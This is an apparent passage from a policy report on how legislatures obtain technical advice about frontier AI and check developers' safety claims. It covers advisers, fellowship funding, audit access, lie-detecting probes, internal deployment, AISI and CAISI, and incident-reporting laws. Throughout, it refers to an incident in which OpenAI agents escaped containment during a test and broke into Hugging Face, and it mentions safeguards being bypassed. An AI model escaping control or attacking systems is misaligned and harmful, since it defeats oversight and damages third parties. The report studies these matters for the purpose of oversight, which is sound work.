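| Short note | Weeks to a few months | The basics in a few pages | New evidence and detailed policy options |
| Living document | A first version, then regular updates | A current account in one place | A fixed text, and full review of each change |
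| Rapid answer | Hours to two weeks | Help with a particular bill or hearing | Time to check claims, and often publication |

Short notes suit subjects with plenty of research that members don't have time to read. Germany's TAB published a background paper on ChatGPT in April 2023, less than five months after the chatbot's release, when many legislators were still learning what it was. GAO's Spotlights and POST's briefings serve the same purpose. A note of a few pages can report that experts disagree but has little room to examine why.

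A living document is a report that its authors keep updating. The Congressional Research Service already revises many of its reports and dates each version. For frontier AI, a research service could keep a page on each developer, listing its current models, outside tests, known incidents and unanswered questions. Committees would then not each have to do the same search before a hearing. But these pages would need permanent staff, and members could confuse a debate by quoting different versions. Keeping old versions online with a list of changes would mostly prevent that confusion.

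Rapid answers are the most useful format just before a vote, but also the most likely to be wrong. If Takano's office had existed on 21 July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack on Hugging Face, and a member had asked that day what had happened, the office would have had to answer by 4 August. Its answer would have been in time for the House Democrats' letters of 10 August, but would have relied on the early accounts of the agents' motive, which METR and Redwood corrected only on 26 August.

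The member would still have been better off with the early answer if it said which claims came only from OpenAI. After 26 August, the office should have sent a correction to everyone who had received the first version. The 14-day rule, as MeriTalk describes it, covers only the reply. Congress could also require the office to correct its replies, which would take little effort and would matter more on AI than on most subjects.

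Rapid answers can also lead to duplicated research if they stay private. CRS often writes confidential replies for individual members, which makes it easier for them to ask basic questions, but another member may later request the same work. The new office could publish its technical findings after a few weeks without naming the member who asked.

A committee preparing a frontier AI bill could combine these formats. It could ask for a rapid answer on the latest incident, keep an up-to-date page on the developers, and commission a full study of the disclosure rules, with interim findings due before the committee starts amending the bill. If the full study came out 18 months later, the committee could still use it to review how the law was working.

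## Finding independent technical advice

A committee needs someone who can tell a good answer from a poor one, whether it is commissioning a study, visiting a company or holding a hearing. Suppose a company testifies that its new model refused 99% of requests for help in making a biological weapon. A technical adviser would ask whether the testers had tried common ways of getting around refusals, and what the model could do without its safeguards. The adviser would also point out that if each attempt had an independent 1% chance of working, someone who tried 100 times would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

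### How few advisers there are

Congress doesn't appear to publish a count of its staff with technical training, so the available figures are indirect. At a 2019 hearing, the House Science, Space, and Technology Committee said that many of its expert staff had PhDs, and that they also helped members' offices and some other committees. But the committee had lost nearly half its staff between 1994 and 2015, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Creating a Science and Technology Hub in Congress*. *Building Science and Technology Expertise in Congress* (Kornberg and Kinsella, 2023) cites a 2016 survey in which 81% of senior congressional staff called access to good nonpartisan expertise "very important", but only 24% were "very satisfied" with what they had.

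Transformer reports that GAO's science and technology team has more than doubled since 2019, to over 100 people. GAO says the team gave Congress over 90 technical consultations in 2024. That is fewer than two a week for 535 voting members and their committees.

Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, told Transformer that congressional aides come to him saying only that their boss wants to "do something on AI". He thinks the shortage of technical staff is worst on the right. His organisation trains such staff, so it has a stake in the problem, but the 2016 survey also suggests they are needed.

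The New Republic argues that Congress has plenty of advice but lacks people to sort through it. It cites a September 2026 Axios report that more than two dozen members of Congress and governors rarely or never used AI. It responds that members oversee NASA without having been to space. That is a fair defence of the members, but their advisers would find it hard to judge claims about AI agents without ever having used one.

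### What the companies spend

Companies can give Congress as much advice as it will accept. According to Fortune (2026), Alphabet (Google's parent), Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI employed 307 lobbyists in early 2026, more than one for every two members of Congress. Some of them presumably work mostly on subjects other than AI. Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* reports that Washington lobbyists received almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025.

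Meta spent $5.9 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026). *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, puts the combined spending of OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia in the same quarter at about $7.5 million, 61% more than a year earlier. The figures in the three companies' filings add up to only $5.79 million. Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) attributes the gap to different accounting methods, so the $7.5 million total is best treated as approximate.

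POGO notes that some of the companies spending this money favour more oversight. But even a lobbyist who supports a bill has little reason to point out a gap in it that benefits the client.

### Five ways to get technical advice

| Source | Cost to the legislature | Speed | Depth | Main conflict of interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent specialists | Full salaries every year | Slow to hire, then available at once | Good memory of past evidence, but technical knowledge can date | Hopes of a later job in lobbying or at a developer |
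| Specialist adviser for one inquiry | Fees for the work done | Weeks | Deep on one subject | Research grants, consultancy, shares |
| Fellows whom outside bodies pay | Little beyond a desk and supervision | Usually a yearly intake | Recent technical experience, but little knowledge of the legislature | The funder's aims and the fellow's next job |
| Staff on loan from agencies | Often little, if the agency keeps paying them | Weeks or months, if the agency agrees | May have tested the models themselves | Loyalty to an agency that the committee also oversees |
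| Standing panel of academics | Expenses or modest fees | Slow to set up, then days for a first opinion | Broad, with little inside knowledge | Industry grants and attachment to their own theories |

Permanent specialists are best for work that continues from one inquiry to the next, such as remembering what a company said three years ago. Fong, Lowande and Rauh (2023), in *Expertise Acquisition in Congress*, combined employment records with attendance at training sessions run by three nonprofits and found that congressional staff were more likely to acquire expertise when their jobs were more secure. But permanent staff also have conflicts of interest. According to the *Congressional Capacity Brief*, roughly half of the staff who planned to move to the private sector wanted to become lobbyists.

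British committees often use specialist advisers. House of Commons rules allow committees to appoint them to "elucidate matters of complexity" (UK Parliament, 2022). The advisers are contractors, and a committee normally appoints them for one subject or inquiry (Hansard, 2002). Their work usually includes explaining policy and helping members interpret evidence (UK Parliament, *Arrangements for recruitment of Specialist Advisers*, 2010).

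Mike Wooldridge, a computer science professor at Oxford, advised the House of Lords inquiry into large language models, according to Hansard's *Large Language Models and Generative AI* (2024). Even an excellent adviser is of limited help if members have no time for follow-up questions, and in this inquiry the chair ran out of time to press Meta on whether it could recall an unsafe model.

Agencies can also lend employees, known as detailees, to Congress. Harvard's Belfer Center groups them with fellows as temporary staff who often bring specific technical skills. A tester from CAISI, the federal AI testing body, could help a committee understand OpenAI's test results. But they would be a poor choice for an inquiry into whether CAISI tests models properly, since CAISI would still be their employer.

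A standing panel is useful when experts disagree, because legislators can hear the disagreement before they choose an adviser. Transformer describes a group of about a dozen AI experts who regularly advise Canadian policymakers. A panel that meets a few times a year can't read every safety report, so it would work best alongside permanent staff who send it specific questions.

### Who pays for the fellows

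TechCongress, a nonprofit, has placed 140 technology experts in congressional offices for a year each, and 16 more started in January 2026, according to Roll Call's *Trading startups for statutes* (2026). Fellows don't always work on what they expected. One had hoped to work on consumer protection but instead worked on a broadband bill in the House Speaker's office. She later worked on AI policy at the Commerce Department.

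*From Fellows to Staffers* (2025) reported that 30 of TechCongress' first 130 fellows had become full-time congressional staff. Most of the others left Congress, although TechCongress' founder says two-thirds of graduates move into public service or nonprofits.

The biggest dispute is about the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which places experts in AI and biotechnology in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* lists $30.1 million in grants from 11 funders between 2022 and 2024. The largest was $11.8 million from Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna.

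The couple also fund Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, which provided Horizon's first $2.9 million. The Chronicle of Philanthropy notes that Open Philanthropy was also an early backer of OpenAI. Another $14 million, nearly half of the recorded total, came through the National Philanthropic Trust and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. Both pass on money from donors, whose names may not appear in the public filings.

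Open Philanthropy has close ties to effective altruism, a movement in which many people think AI could cause a catastrophe. Some critics fear that the fellows it funds will draw Congress's attention away from present harms and toward distant dangers. Tim Stretton of POGO objects to fellows working on policies that their funders have an interest in. In *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, he told the Washington Examiner that the AI industry was "inserting its staffers into Congress".

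The article's main example is Senator Jim Banks, a Republican who hosted a Horizon fellow and introduced a bill to give American buyers of advanced chips priority over foreign ones. His office did not respond when asked whether the fellow had worked on the bill. The example is weak evidence of influence, because a senator worried about China could easily have supported such a bill anyway. It is also hard to reconcile with Stretton's description, since the bill would have restricted sales by Nvidia, one of the industry's largest companies.

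Horizon replies that it takes no policy positions, doesn't screen applicants for ideology and lets host offices direct fellows' work. The Washington Examiner counted nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. Some fellows have published essays against heavy regulation of AI.

These replies are a good answer to the charge that Horizon tells fellows what to argue, but they don't address self-selection. People who already worry about AI catastrophes may be more likely to apply to a programme whose main funders share that worry. A host office can reduce this risk by asking who pays the fellow and getting a second opinion from someone with different funders.

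Policymakers and staff who attend AI training should know who paid for each session, as with any sponsored trip. For example, the Foundation for American Innovation runs an AI policy fellowship for conservative staff already in government and co-sponsors a network for senior policymakers that includes trips to San Francisco to hear from AI companies.

Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute broadly welcomes privately funded fellowships but asked Transformer why Congress doesn't hire the fellows itself. Grantable's *Horizon Fellowship* lists pay of $113,000 a year, plus up to $21,000 for health care, training and moving costs. On those terms, Congress could hire 40 specialists for about $5.4 million a year, less than Meta spent on lobbying in one quarter. Some would still leave for much higher pay at a developer. The British government exempted its AI Security Institute from the usual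 civil service pay limits for this reason, and a legislature could do the same for a few posts.

### What an adviser should do

Before a hearing on a developer's latest model, the adviser should compare the company's safety report with the previous one and write a two-page note on what changed. For each main question, members need to know what a complete answer would contain, how the witness might avoid giving one, and what to ask next. If a witness is likely to say the model "passed" a test, the adviser should explain in the note who set the pass mark and whether they set it before seeing the result.

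During the hearing, the adviser should sit close enough to pass notes to the chair. Notes should be short, such as "He answered about the public version. Ask about the one they use internally." The adviser should also tell the chair when an answer is good enough to move on, which saves time for harder questions.

Over the next few days, the adviser should go through the transcript and mark which technical claims the company's documents support, which they contradict and which they don't address. The adviser can then help draft the follow-up letter and check the committee's report for technical mistakes. Members should decide how much risk the public ought to accept, because that is a political judgement. The adviser should explain what is known about the risk and say where their own expertise ends.

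### What a disclosure of interests should contain

A statement that an adviser has "no relevant interests" is too vague, because the adviser has decided what is relevant. A committee should ask for:

- every employer and client in the past five years, including unpaid roles;
- shares, options and promised shares in AI companies, chip makers and their large investors, including those of a spouse;
- research grants, free computing power and special access to models, with the name of the provider;
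- for a fellow, who pays the salary and who the main donors to that organisation are;
- confidentiality or non-disparagement agreements that might prevent the adviser from speaking openly;
- job offers and current job negotiations;
- bills or policies that the adviser has publicly campaigned for or against.

The committee should publish the disclosure, except for private details such as exact share values, and ask the adviser to update it when anything changes. Job offers are easy to miss because they can arrive halfway through an inquiry.

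If a committee excluded everyone with a conflict of interest, very few of the remaining candidates would have worked on a frontier model. The committee would do better to appoint two advisers with different ties, such as a former OpenAI engineer and an academic who takes no industry money. The engineer could explain how OpenAI's tests work but, if they still owned shares in the company, should not decide which of its competitors the committee questions hardest.

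### AI tools for committee staff

Committee staff can also use AI models to help them read long documents, such as the August reports on the Hugging Face attack. *The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models* (2026) describes using the models in policymaking to collect material, compare it, find patterns across documents and write first drafts. The comparisons and patterns should be in a form that people can review.

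In *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, Caputo (2026) proposes a system to help Congress oversee federal agencies. An agency's records on a new rule would go into a database, and staff could ask an AI model which assumptions lay behind a cost estimate or what alternatives the agency had considered. The model could also alert members to new rules they were likely to care about. Caputo argues that Congress would then depend less on outsiders to raise the alarm, but accepts that the system wouldn't help if members didn't want to oversee the agency.

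The proposal would be harder to apply to AI developers because they can often choose what to publish, while an agency that makes a rule has to compile a record of its reasons. An AI model could search a safety report thoroughly and still miss a test that the company left out. It would be more useful for comparing documents over time, for instance by listing every danger threshold that a company changed between two versions of its safety policy.

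Staff would have to check the results, since models can still invent or miss information. They should ask for a page reference for every claim and read that page. Models may also be politically biased. *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (2026), which tested six commercial models on real Romanian bills, cites earlier research that found a left-leaning bias in most such models. That research used abstract political quizzes, so it doesn't show how much the bias would affect a summary of a safety report. Even so, a multiparty committee should have staff from more than one party check important summaries.

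If a committee used Claude to examine Anthropic's safety report, the model's answers might be biased in Anthropic's favor, and members could not easily tell. Unless the committee ran the model through another provider, its questions would also pass through Anthropic's systems and could reveal what it planned to ask at a hearing. Contract terms can limit who sees the questions, but staff should never enter a whistleblower's evidence into a product of the company it concerns.

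Caputo warns that vendors could gain power over public bodies that come to depend on their tools. Suggested protections include a right to audit the tools, the ability to switch suppliers, and in-house staff who can evaluate the tools. GAO or the Congressional Research Service could build and maintain the tools, so individual committees wouldn't have to accept whatever a company offered.

For sensitive work, a legislature could run a downloadable model on its own computers. The model might still come from a company under scrutiny, such as Meta, but the company wouldn't see the questions. For public documents, staff could give the same task to products from two competing developers and investigate where the answers differ. Agreement wouldn't prove that both were right, because models can make the same mistakes. Staff should first test each tool on documents they know well, such as two old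 transcripts between which a company changed its position, and see whether it finds the change.

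## Checking what companies say

A technical adviser can tell a committee what evidence is missing but usually can't supply it. If a developer's witness testifies that "this model was safe to release", a team checking that claim would want five things, and a legislature can easily get only some of them.

| Evidence | What it would show | Can a legislature get it? |
|---|---|---|
| Test results | Whether the model stayed within the developer's own limits | Usually. Developers publish many results, and a committee can ask for the rest |
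| Test set-up | Whether the test was hard enough | In part. OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face attack left out the exact instructions its staff gave the models |
| The model itself | Whether outsiders get the same results | The public version, through an ordinary account. An unreleased version only if the developer agrees |
| Logs | What the model did in tests and after release | Only with the developer's consent or a subpoena, and specialists have to read them |
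| Computing power to rerun tests | Whether the results hold over many more attempts | It could pay for the computing, but for most frontier models it would still need the developer's permission |

The last item is easy to underestimate. Suppose the company says that its model helps with a certain dangerous request less than once in 1,000 attempts. To be 95% confident of that, a tester needs about 3,000 independent attempts in a row without a failure. This takes little computing time if each attempt is a short question. If each attempt is an agent working for two hours, checking that one number takes 6,000 hours of running the model.

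Even all five together would show only how often the model fails and how badly, not whether that is acceptable.

### How much access an auditor needs

Companies resist giving auditors access to their models' internal workings, partly to protect trade secrets. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, tested how much difference that access makes. They simulated three kinds of audit, so they knew the right answers and could measure how often the auditor found them.

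Each simulated auditor was a "probe", a small neural network trained for one task. The probes differed in how much of the audited model they could access, how many queries they could make and how large they were. In the paper, "compute" means the probe's size, so the results don't show how many chips a government would need to rerun a developer's tests.

| Task | Models audited | What helped most |
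|---|---|---|
| Measure how differently a model treats two groups | 1,650 small classifiers, which sort cases into two categories | More queries and a larger probe. Each cut the average error by up to 0.10, and more access by 0.03 at most |
| Detect a developer that passes off the model's response to a different input | 1,500 small classifiers | Access. With only the model's final answers, the probe did no better than guessing |
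| Detect lies by a language model | Four downloadable models, including versions of Llama and Gemma | Access to one internal layer, a stage in the model's calculations |

On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, a lie-detection probe given 3,000 transcripts but no data from inside the model scored 0.90 on average. A probe given only 100 transcripts and data from a single internal layer scored 0.92, and one given that layer's data and all 3,000 transcripts scored 0.98. Adding more layers improved the score very little.

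Goyal and colleagues conclude that auditors and companies could bargain. An auditor who can't see inside a model might accept more queries instead. This would work well for measuring bias, but no number of queries helped catch a developer that tampers with the answers. Undercover testing, which GAO did with four chatbots, partly avoids tampering because the company doesn't know which customer is the auditor, but it only works on products the public can use.

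The lie detectors also did much worse on kinds of lies that were not in their training data. With full access and the most data, their average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. More access sometimes made this worse, perhaps because the probes had been fitted too closely to one kind of lie. If a company says that a lie detector has shown its model to be honest, a committee should therefore be sceptical and ask what kinds of lies the detector was trained on. The first two tasks used tiny models, so the exact numbers probably won't carry over to frontier systems.

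Real auditors have had less access than the simulated ones. The METR and Redwood researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack could read internal records at OpenAI, but Goyal and colleagues note that the investigators had to keep to seven agreed questions and could not query the main model involved. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the investigators' report.

### Models that never leave the company

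Access is hardest to get when a developer uses a model only inside the company, which is known as internal deployment. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) points out that these models don't generate the customer complaints, tests by outside researchers and press coverage that models on sale do. An internal model may also have fewer safeguards and more power, such as permission to change the company's code or start training another model.

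They compared the EU's AI Act, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a proposed federal law, and found three gaps.

- **Coverage.** The California and New York laws explicitly cover internal use, but they don't define important terms such as "extensively". Under the proposed federal law, enforcement would begin only when a company released a model to outsiders.
- **Timing.** A company can change an internal model every day, while the two state laws ask for a summary each quarter. Neither defines which changes would require an earlier update. The EU rules require a new assessment after a material change, but the developer decides what counts as material.
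- **Information.** Regulators can't find out independently which internal models exist. In Kwon and Casper's words, "oversight requires information that only oversight could compel".

The paper came out in January 2026, and the July attack fits its argument well. Nobody outside OpenAI knew about the unreleased prototype that carried out most of the attack, so nobody outside could have asked for its test results.

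Before asking whether a particular model is safe, a committee can ask each developer how many models its staff use that are more capable than anything on sale, and what those models have permission to do. This would only partly solve the problem, because the committee would still have to trust the answer unless a body with better access could check it.

### Britain's AI Security Institute

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is the best-known body of that kind. A Bloomberg column in Mint puts its annual budget at about £66 million and its technical staff at more than 100, some of them from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. By October 2025 it had tested over 30 models, according to a written answer to Parliament. Under voluntary agreements, developers let it test models before release and get expert feedback in return.

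AISI has no power to stop a release, as its director confirmed to MPs in October 2026. In January of that year, an MP had asked what the government could do if AISI found that a model posed a serious risk of helping people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. The minister, Kanishka Narayan, replied in writing that laws for particular sectors gave the government powers. He cited laws on chemical and biological incidents and a procurement law that can keep risky suppliers out of public contracts, but did not mention any power to delay the model.

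In June, according to Hansard, a member of the House of Lords said that AISI had found ways around the safeguards of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos before their launch, including some that could reveal instructions for making dangerous substances, and that Anthropic had gone ahead with the release anyway. The peer asked for a legal power to delay or prevent such launches. The minister confirmed that AISI had tested the models but did not say whether the peer's account of the results was right, and defended regulation by sector.

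AISI's tests also can't cover everything a product might do. The MP Anneliese Dodds told the Commons that the tests had not prevented Grok from producing over three million sexualised images, according to Westminster Brief.

#### Losing access to American models

AISI depends on the US government's goodwill as well as the companies'. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Secretary ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic suspended access for every customer because it could not easily separate foreign nationals from other users, according to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*. The order relied on export controls, which are meant to keep sensitive technology out of foreign hands. It showed that a government can halt access to a model at short notice if it has a suitable law, even one written for another purpose.

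The next dispute, over testing, began in September, when AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that Anthropic had not given the institute Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic said only some US organisations could use it. Later that month, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their newest models with AISI until the US government had tested them, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* says a British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg.

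The Politico report suggested that Anthropic had refused at least partly because the US government asked it to, although the refusal had first looked like an attempt to avoid scrutiny. This matters to a British committee because putting pressure on Anthropic's London staff would not change White House policy.

AISI kept some access to new models. De Zoete said it had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release. In October Narayan announced that it was evaluating the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but he did not name them all, according to The Indian Express. He conceded that Britain had to be "clear-eyed" about relying on another country's technology.

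Parliament can't easily follow these changes. In January an MP asked whether AISI had been able to test the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta before their release. Narayan replied that the government did not give a "running commentary", because of commercial and security sensitivities. Those sensitivities may justify keeping test results private, but they are a weak reason to hide whether a test took place, since Google's model was already known to have been tested.

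### The American testing centre

The US equivalent, CAISI, is part of the Commerce Department. Like AISI, it tests models before release under voluntary agreements, focusing on cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's.

CAISI's position weakened during 2026. The administration removed one director in April after four days in the job, and his replacement resigned in July. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order that gave national security agencies the lead in a new, classified process for assessing frontier models. A week later the Wall Street Journal reported that CAISI had received orders to stop publishing its findings.

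Testing under the order is voluntary. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* explains that developers may give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners, but that the order rules out mandatory licensing. A classified process may well produce better evidence about hacking, because the National Security Agency (NSA) knows more about it than almost anyone. But most members of Congress would see little of that evidence, and the public none.

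Members of both parties objected to the halt on publishing. On 26 June, Ted Budd, a Republican senator, asked the White House to let CAISI publish its research where possible, arguing that other researchers learn from it (Office of Senator Budd, *CAISI Letter*, 2026). The day before, the House science committee had advanced a bill to put CAISI into law (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). This would make the centre harder for a president to abolish, but the law would also have to protect its right to publish.

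In August Ro Khanna, a senior House Democrat, asked the Commerce Secretary to justify the changes of director and the reported ban on publishing. His letter also shows that the ban was not complete, since it cites a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, that CAISI and AISI published in July (Khanna, 2026). The testers found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks. They did not need the developer's cooperation because anyone can download Kimi K3.

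In November the Associated Press reported in *Staff at the US center for AI safety* that CAISI had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, but still no permanent head. Two former officials said its staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear the White House could soften findings that the industry dislikes, while others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more money and influence. Both could be true, so a committee should ask CAISI's staff whether anyone outside the centre has changed or delayed a finding.

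### Questioning ministers and agencies

Committees can also ask ministers and agencies what they know about developers and how they have acted on that knowledge, because a legislature has more power over its own government than over a developer.

Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, took this approach after the Hugging Face attack. On 4 September 2026 she wrote to Narayan with four questions, set out in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026):

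- What did the incident mean for the UK's AI safety framework?
- What reporting requirements applied to such incidents, and were they adequate?
- What had the government discussed with developers about containing their models, and how confident was it in their testing before release?
- Were voluntary commitments still sufficient?

Onwurah gave the minister two weeks to reply and said she would publish his answer. The second of her four questions is the best because its first half, whether a law required OpenAI to tell the British government, has a factual answer. The question about confidence is weaker because a minister can express confidence without giving evidence. She could also have asked when AISI first learned that OpenAI's agents had escaped, and whether it heard from OpenAI or from the news.

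The same letter raised a conflict of interest inside government. Matt Clifford had taken a lobbying role at Anthropic while remaining chair of ARIA, a public agency that funds research. Onwurah asked what checks the government had made first. A committee that relies on public bodies for independent knowledge of AI companies also needs to ask about conflicts of interest in those bodies.

#### The Bank of England and the National Cyber Security Centre

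The Treasury Committee used the same method on a narrower subject. On 25 June it wrote to the Bank of England about the danger that frontier models could help people attack banks, and it published the correspondence on 14 July, according to its *Correspondence to Bank of England on frontier AI models* (2026).

The Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, replied in two weeks. Bailey (2026) told the committee that frontier models had advanced faster than many experts expected, and that banks might have to fix software flaws much more quickly. He described the Bank's work with AISI and other authorities and its plans for testing how the financial system would cope. His reply is much more useful to a financial committee than a developer's general view of cyber risk, because the Bank knows how banks would be affected.

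Bailey's letter also shows the limits of asking an agency. Some of his evidence depended on the developers, including AISI's tests of GPT-5.5, which rely on OpenAI's cooperation, and Anthropic's own count of 23,019 possible flaws that Mythos had found. He withheld information about individual banks because the Bank had obtained it as their supervisor, though the committee could ask to see some of it privately.

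Bailey wrote in his letter of 9 July that success in simulations did not by itself show that models could reliably attack well-defended targets in the real world. Two days later, OpenAI's agents began breaking into Hugging Face. A team at OpenAI had known since May that agents were reaching the internet. One break-in doesn't prove Bailey wrong, and he had warned that the models' limits might not last. But OpenAI, which the Bank doesn't supervise, had the most relevant evidence.

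The committee wrote to the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cybersecurity agency, on the same day. The NCSC replied on 16 July, but the committee did not publish the reply until 2 September (Treasury Committee, *Correspondence from the National Cyber Security Centre to the Chair*, 2026). The summer recess probably explains much of the delay. In those 48 days, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed their incidents and outside researchers published a long review. For frontier AI, a committee should publish an agency's letter as soon as it arrives and ask for an update if later events make it out of date.

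Members of Congress also write to agencies. In August, five Democratic senators asked the Trump administration to explain its policy on limiting access to advanced models, according to the Washington Examiner's *Senate Democrats ask Trump administration for answers on advanced AI models* (2026). The companies could not have answered because the government made the policy.

### What reporting laws add

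Agencies would depend less on companies' goodwill if the law required companies to give them information. Several laws now do this, but legislatures get much less information under them than governments do.

| Law | What developers must report | Who receives it | What the legislature sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force | Critical safety incidents within 15 days, and summaries of the risks from internal use | The state's Office of Emergency Services | A yearly summary from 2027, without identifying details |
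| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Critical safety incidents within 72 hours, and summaries of the risks from internal use | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The office's yearly report |
| EU AI Act, in force for general-purpose models | Serious incidents, and detailed reports on the riskiest models | The European Commission's AI Office, and national authorities where relevant | No routine access to individual reports |
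| FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress | Critical safety incidents within 72 hours | A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security | A yearly GAO report on whether auditors remain independent |

Illinois's SB 315 is similar to California's law and takes effect in January 2027. Its main addition is a yearly independent audit of large developers, starting in 2028, which the law firm Morrison Foerster says is the first such requirement in any state law. Kwon and Casper criticise the California and New York laws for having no independent way to verify what companies report, and an auditor could help with that. Illinois legislators should find out now how much of the auditors' work they will be able to read.

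What a company must report depends on how the law defines an incident. Goyal and colleagues point out that the catastrophic-risk part of SB 53's definition covers a model's behaviour outside an evaluation. This helps explain why the Hugging Face attack fell below the law's threshold, since OpenAI's agents were taking a test when they escaped. A company therefore has the weakest duty to report during testing, when it uses its least restricted models.

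The EU has the strongest powers of the jurisdictions in the table. Since August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, test the models itself and impose fines. Those powers may not cover a model that a company offers only to American customers. Members of the European Parliament can question the Commission about what it finds, but the law keeps companies' confidential information out of public view.

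#### The FRONTIER Act

Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act with four co-sponsors in July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. The bill grew out of a 269-page draft that Obernolte helped publish in the spring. The House referred it to two committees, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), and it will lapse in January unless Congress passes it.

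The bill would treat losing control of a model as a reportable incident even if nobody was harmed, so it would probably have covered the July attack. Large developers would have to hire independent auditors, and the Under Secretary would license the bodies that do the most demanding checks, according to the Office of Representative Trahan (2026). The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, including one in internal use, a power that neither AISI nor CAISI has.

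The bill also has serious gaps. The new office would receive reports but have no power to subpoena documents or investigate what happened. The bill doesn't protect whistleblowers, although the earlier draft did. It would also override the parts of the California, New York and Illinois laws that deal with transparency, audits and incident reports, so state legislatures would lose information they are just beginning to receive.

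A rival bill, Nathaniel Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act, would give companies seven days to report dangerous incidents to the Commerce Department. That is longer than the FRONTIER Act's 72 hours. But the department would then have 48 hours to tell Congress about the most serious incidents, according to PYMNTS, so Congress would not have to wait for a yearly report or a newspaper story. A single bill could include both the 72-hour deadline for companies and the 48-hour deadline for the department.

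### Subpoenas from a regulator

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection and competition law, can demand documents and sworn written answers from companies, and it can ask a federal court to order a company to comply. It used this legal power, which CAISI and AISI lack, when it issued its subpoenas in October 2026.

The FTC can help check safety claims because it can act against companies that deceive their customers. If a developer advertised a model as safe while its own tests showed otherwise, the FTC could demand the tests and compare the two. But it can't license models, and it may have little to investigate if no customer has used the model.

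A congressional committee could obtain company documents from the FTC without fighting the company for them in court. The FTC has to keep companies' confidential material from the public, but federal law does not let it use that duty to refuse a committee's request. It must tell the company about the request. The committee would have to take care not to disrupt an open investigation. An investigation can also end for political reasons, because the president can now dismiss the FTC's commissioners following a Supreme Court ruling in June 2026.

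### Can lawmakers leave it to the agencies?

One view is that legislators don't need to understand frontier models themselves, just as they don't inspect aircraft or test medicines themselves. They create a competent agency, give it money and powers, and check that it does its job. This is a sensible division of labour, and a committee seems unlikely ever to match AISI's hundred or more technical staff.

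But the comparison with aircraft and medicines assumes that the agency has similar powers. An aviation regulator can ground a plane, and a medicines regulator can refuse to approve a drug. AISI has the expertise but can't require developers to show it a model. Neither can CAISI, which has also had trouble keeping a director. A legislature that delegated the job to either body today would depend on developers agreeing to take part.

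Others conclude that an agency that depends on company goodwill leaves lawmakers as uninformed as before. The September dispute over Mythos 5.1 supports this view, as does the government's refusal to say which models AISI could test. Such an agency may also hesitate to criticise a company publicly for fear of losing access to its next model.

Voluntary testing gives lawmakers some real information. Bailey could give the Treasury Committee a better answer because AISI had tested GPT-5.5. A peer could ask about flaws in Fable 5's safeguards because AISI had looked for them. AISI's director told a committee that Anthropic had withheld Mythos 5.1, which is partly how Parliament learned of it. But voluntary testing is least dependable when a company or its government has a reason to refuse it.

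Some members of Congress want to make access compulsory. Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced a bill in November 2026 that would require developers to give the NSA their most powerful models before release. The agency would have 30 days to review each model, or 60 with an extension, and a company would generally have to follow its recommendations before releasing the model, according to MeriTalk. If the government missed the deadline, the company could release the model. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, proposed in October requiring developers to give qualified testers and auditors the access they need, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*.

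Gottheimer's bill would solve the access problem for the government but not necessarily for Congress, since an intelligence agency would hold the results. Cantwell's plan includes independent audits and the disclosure of serious risks, which would make more information public. Congress could combine the two by letting the NSA do the secret work and requiring a separate report to the committees that oversee AI.

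That report could leave out trade secrets. For each model the agency asked to test, it could record whether the developer agreed, how many days the testers had, whether they could see the logs, and whether the company released the model with a serious warning still unresolved. British ministers could publish the same information about AISI now, without a new law.

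## Running a whole inquiry and judging its results

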